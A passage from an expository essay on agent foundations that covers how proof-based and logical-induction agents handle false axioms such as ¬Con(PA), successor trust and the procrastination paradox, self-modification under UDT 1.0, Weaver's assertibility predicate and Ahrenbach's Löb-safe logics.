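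In principle the rule gives up no true existence claims, since each has a witness that PA can verify by calculation. In practice the witness may be too large to write down, as with Friedman's statement about trees, but a program that had to reach such a number would halt too late for any agent to collect a reward. The rule's main drawback concerns tasks that will finish in reasonable time, but for which the agent can prove only that they finish, not when. The agent has to turn these down, or wait for a fixed period and then take its fallback. If it waits 30 days for the program and then takes the 5, a false theorem delays it by only 30 days.

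### Getting a program out of a proof

For a totality claim, which says that for every x some y passes a check, the agent can ask for a program that computes y from x. Stephen Kleene's 1945 realizability method extracts such a program from a constructive proof of the claim. A case distinction in the proof becomes a branch in the program, and an induction becomes a recursion. PA is not constructive, but Georg Kreisel showed that every totality claim it proves also has a constructive proof.

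The agent can run the check on whatever y the program returns, so a wrong answer does no harm. Whether the program returns anything still depends on the axioms. Extraction turns each axiom used in the proof into a piece of code. The axiom ¬Con(PA) states that some number codes a contradiction in PA, so its code would have to supply that number. No such number exists, so the best the code can do is search forever. A program extracted from a T-proof therefore runs forever on any input for which it needs that number.

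PA's axioms are true, so the programs extracted from its proofs halt, but PA cannot prove this in general. If it could, it would prove that each of its existence theorems has a witness, which would establish its own Σ1-soundness and hence its own consistency.

Extraction is most useful to an agent that can wait for the answer. Such an agent can run the program with a time limit and act only if it returns a y that passes the check. An agent that must decide now whether to release the program for all future inputs does not have this protection.

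### One theory for safety and another for progress

A designer can use a strong theory S for universal claims, which require S only to be consistent, and a weaker theory W for claims that something will happen, which require W to be Σ1-sound. Both theories should contain PA.

Some plans need both kinds of claim. Suppose an agent wants to install a pump controller that always keeps the pressure within a limit and answers every request. The controller locks itself permanently if a certain quantity ever becomes negative. S proves that the pressure stays within the limit and that the quantity never becomes negative, but W is too weak to prove either. W does prove that if the quantity never becomes negative, the controller answers every request.

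The agent can combine the two theories. Let U be the claim about the quantity. S proves U, and U is universal, so it is true if S is consistent. Adding a true universal claim to a Σ1-sound theory keeps it Σ1-sound, so every request does get an answer, as W + U proves. S has also proved the pressure claim, which is universal and so true for the same reason. The plan is therefore safe, even if S proves false existence claims. T itself could serve as S.

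Only universal theorems may pass from S to W, since W would otherwise inherit any false existence claims of S. If a goal contains "or", the agent has to prove it in W, with universal theorems of S as extra axioms if needed. A proof in S is not enough, because S might prove "either the valve stays shut or the alarm sounds" only by wrongly proving that the alarm sounds.

The agent still cannot act on results that W cannot prove even with the universal claims imported from S. If W is PA and S is ZFC, the agent withholds the program that reports the lengths of Goodstein sequences, because PA plus true universal claims cannot prove that all these sequences end. The division also does not protect against contradictions in S. An inconsistent S proves every universal claim, and importing a false one makes W inconsistent too.

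In the water-network example, suppose that 40 of the 60 extra theorems are universal claims and the other 20 are claims that something will happen. With the earlier guesses about the axioms, using the stronger theory for all 60 loses about 80 units a year compared with PA. Using it only for the 40 universal claims, and PA for everything else, gains 80 − 50,002 × 0.1%, or about 30 units a year, so it is better than using either theory for everything.

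### What a logical inductor believes about a false theorem

An agent could also weigh probabilities instead of acting only on theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of logic and revises them every day. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slower process lists the theorems of a fixed theory.

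A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares. On each day, we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values compatible with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, so that it risks a finite amount for unlimited gains. A logical inductor is a market that no trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theory whose axioms a program can list.

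The main results on logical inductors assume only that the theory is consistent and can describe computations, so they apply to T. One result is that the probability of every theorem tends to 1. If the price of a theorem stayed at 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem appeared on the list and then buy a share every day, gaining 0.1 each time. The probability that a logical inductor over T gives to the false theorem that the search for a contradiction in PA succeeds therefore tends to 1. Trading can't correct this error, because T's theorems determine which shares pay.

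Yet the inductor assigns a low probability to the search succeeding soon. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that the search halts within f(n) steps tends to 0 as n increases. Each of these bounded claims is false, and T refutes it by calculation. The inductor learns the pattern long before anyone could carry out the calculations.

| Sentence | Probability over PA | Probability over T |
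|---|---|---|
| "The search halts within f(n) steps", on day n | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| "The search halts" | Settles strictly between 0 and 1 | Tends to 1 |
| "PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols", on day n | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1 |

Suppose the waiting agent maximises expected utility with these probabilities. Over T, it eventually values waiting at almost 10, so it waits forever, just as the proof-based agent does. It may also wait forever over PA. There, the probability that the search halts converges to some value p strictly between 0 and 1, because PA proves neither the claim nor its negation. The theorems don't guarantee that p is small. If p is above 0.5, the agent values waiting at more than 5 and waits forever even though PA is sound, whereas a proof-based agent using PA would take the 5.

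Even after a trillion failed steps, the inductor may remain unsure that the search never halts. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as a reasoner sees all its instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach probabilities that meet this requirement, are coherent in a weak sense, and never rule out a sentence that the theory leaves open. Logical inductors meet the last two conditions but not Gaifman's.

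A deadline solves the problem here too. If the agent values waiting at 10 times the probability that the program halts within 2^n days, this value tends to 0, so the agent eventually takes the 5.

A designer can also leave a doubtful axiom A out of the theory and let the inductor assign it a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's probabilities conditional on A form a logical inductor over the theory with A added. The agent can therefore reason about what follows from A without becoming certain of A. If the theory refutes A, A's probability falls to 0. If A is false but the theory cannot refute it, as with ¬Con(PA), its probability stays above 0 and below 1, so an action that would be disastrous if A were false still counts as risky. This gives some protection against a false axiom, but how much depends on the probability.

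### Trusting later probabilities

Researchers first turned to probabilities because of the problem of successor agents. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent theory from proving that everything it proves is true, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If P(φ), the probability of φ, lies strictly between a and b, the logic assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". This interval can be as narrow as desired, but the logic does not always assign probability 1 to the exact value of P(φ).

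The procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for the next one to press, returns in this logic. Let φ be the sentence "some agent presses the button", and let agent n press it exactly when P(φ) is less than 1 − 1/n. Then:

1. Suppose P(φ) is less than 1. For some n it is then also less than 1 − 1/n.
2. The logic is certain of this inequality, so it is certain that agent n presses the button.
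3. It is therefore certain of φ, so P(φ) = 1, contrary to the assumption.

So P(φ) is 1, and no agent ever presses the button. This is again ω-inconsistency, now in terms of probabilities, because for each agent the logic assigns probability 1 to that agent not pressing, yet it also assigns probability 1 to some agent pressing.

Some researchers find it hard to take the paradox seriously, since no real line of agents is infinite and many methods of reasoning fail in infinite problems. The usual reply is that a person sees at once that someone in particular has to press the button, so a formal model that doesn't capture this leaves out part of good reasoning.

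Exact self-knowledge can cause a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds to a modest set of axioms the rule that if something is certain, then it is certain that it is certain. Take a sentence λ that means "λ is not certain". If λ were certain, the rule would make it certain that λ is certain, and therefore certain that λ is false. Both λ and its negation would then be certain, which the axioms forbid. So λ is not certain, which is what λ states. This argument proves λ from the axioms and the rule, and the axioms make every theorem certain, so λ is also certain, which is a contradiction.

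Logical inductors avoid such contradictions because traders react to prices continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes their orders only slightly. One example is a sentence meaning "my probability on day n is below 0.8". For large n, its probability on day n is so close to 0.8 that no trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below.

Inductors also trust their later probabilities. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, is at least p. This holds only if the threshold is slightly blurred. With a sharp threshold, the property would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5", which is certainly false if that probability is 0.5 or more.

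*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that revises its estimates in response to arguments short of proof, might also be able to trust itself. Learning that a strong argument for a claim exists could then change its estimate before anyone finds the argument. The paper describes this as plausible but says that investigating it properly would require a clearer picture of how such an algorithm would work.

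This self-trust does not correct a false axiom. A logical inductor over T correctly expects that it will later assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that the search halts.

### When an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would rather keep its decision procedure than change it. Their agent uses UDT 1.0, the first version of updateless decision theory. For each observation, it takes the action that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything. A self-modifying action also fixes in advance how the agent will respond to some other observation. Their main theorem makes five assumptions:

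- Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and this response does not modify the agent further.
- Fixing a response is worth exactly as much as an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- Consider the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent knows only that its second response will be the one from this pair, it expects at least as much utility as if it could specify both responses.
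- The agent is certain that the second response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action it will choose.

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By the second assumption, such an action is worth as much as a particular pair of ordinary responses, so it's worth no more than the best pair. By the third, the agent expects at least as much if it leaves the second response to the choice of the best pair. By the fourth and fifth, its ordinary procedure will make that same choice, so the agent can do as well with an ordinary action.

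Demski and colleagues concede that the third assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The argument also requires probabilities that can refer to themselves. Demski and colleagues hope to build a more realistic version on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for an agent that acts on its initial expectations.

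*Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses the third assumption. If it fails by at most ε, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. Errors in the last two assumptions add to this limit in the same way. For an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its rewards, the average error tends to 0.

This result needs further conditions. In one version, the agent's responses to different observations must be statistically independent, and one response must be best whatever the other is. A weaker condition can replace these two, but the agent may then choose a policy that isn't the best overall. In a third version, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. This guarantees the best average result, but an agent that decides only once can't do this. In every version, a self-modification still changes only one response.

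These theorems measure utility by the agent's own expectations, so they imply that a mistaken agent will keep its current design just as a sensible one will. An agent that is certain the search for a contradiction will succeed expects 10 from waiting, so it has no reason to turn itself into an agent that takes the 5. Learning from rewards could correct the mistake, but only if each round of waiting ended on a known day, so that the agent could observe that it had earned nothing.

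### Weaver's assertible sentences

One proposal for restoring self-trust leaves the agent's theory T unchanged and has the agent believe, outside T, that its proofs are sound. Critics reply that a belief which affects the agent's actions works like an extra axiom. If the agent believes that T is sound, it can trust a successor that uses T alone, but not one that also holds this belief, which is the same limitation that a finite stack of theories has.

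Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, changes both the logic and the rule of action. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine cannot act on this report until it checks the proof line by line. One could let the machine treat "A is provable" as equivalent to A when it decides how to act, but this doesn't cover the case where the machine has proved only "A, or A is provable". Either half would be grounds for acting, but the machine has proved neither.

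Weaver adds a predicate, "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms let the agent infer "A is assertible" from A. If A and "A implies B" are assertible, so is B, and if every instance of a universal claim is assertible, so is the claim. A further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The system can then show, by checking a proof one line at a time, that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

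The agent follows a new rule, the box rule, under which "A is assertible" justifies any action that A would justify. This lets it act on the assistant's report and on "A, or A is provable".

The agent gives up the usual inference from "A is assertible" to A, and the usual assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. Either one would lead to a contradiction when applied to a sentence that means "this sentence is not assertible".

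Weaver answers the objection that assertibility is too vague for formal treatment by giving precise axioms and proving the resulting system consistent if the original theory is. Another worry is that the box rule permits too much. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", and deleting "PA proves" from both halves would leave the false sentence "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". Weaver replies that the axioms do not allow this step, because they do not let us infer that "if A, then B" is assertible from "if A is assertible, then B is assertible".

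If the original theory is sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough, and Weaver gives T as a counterexample. T proves that PA proves 0 = 1, so the extended system proves that it proves 0 = 1, and concludes that "0 = 1" is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence is assertible and the box rule permits every action. An ordinary proof-based agent with T can still be trusted to keep a valve shut, because T is consistent, but the box rule permits an agent with T to open it. Weaver's method therefore restores an agent's trust in its own proofs but makes a false axiom more dangerous.

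The box rule suits an assistant that only looks for proofs. For a successor that acts by itself, Weaver offers a more artificial construction. Agent i must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The axioms state that κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for every i. No ordinary numbers satisfy all of these axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them, so they cause no contradiction and prove nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. Each agent can then approve the next if it can prove that the next agent will act. Weaver admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that a standard solution exists. The guarantee is also weaker than desired, because the agents prove only that the goal is assertible many times over, not that they will reach it.

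### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for belief if the logic has four features: it can express self-referential sentences, an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, it believes every theorem, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. The standard logics have the last three features and also include the axiom that beliefs are consistent. If we add self-referential sentences, the agent believes a contradiction, by Löb's theorem.

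Ahrenbach presents two logics that give up the fourth feature, positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief, so an agent that believes φ can't generally infer that it believes that it believes φ. It can still infer that what it knows is true, that it believes what it knows, and that its beliefs don't contradict each other. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ can't also believe that it doesn't know φ. In the second, it may believe this but can't know it.

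One could drop the axiom that knowledge is true instead of dropping introspection. Ahrenbach objects that this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy and would need its own defence. But keeping the axiom leads to a contradiction even without introspection. If the agent knew the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know the sentence, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore a theorem, and since the agent knows every theorem, it knows the sentence.

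Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must handle self-referential sentences, so the logics need a further restriction on knowledge to avoid a contradiction. The models Ahrenbach uses to show that Löb's theorem does not follow contain no such sentences. The belief operator avoids this particular contradiction because the logics include no principle that beliefs are true.

Even with that repair, the logics don't protect an agent from a false axiom. The agent knows every theorem, so if ¬Con(PA) is one of its axioms, it "knows" that PA is inconsistent.

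Avoiding Löb's theorem may also have a drawback, because FairBots rely on it, or on Critch's bounded version, to cooperate with their copies. Ahrenbach presents the Löb-safe logics as a complement to the work on FairBots and leaves open whether agents that use these logics would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.
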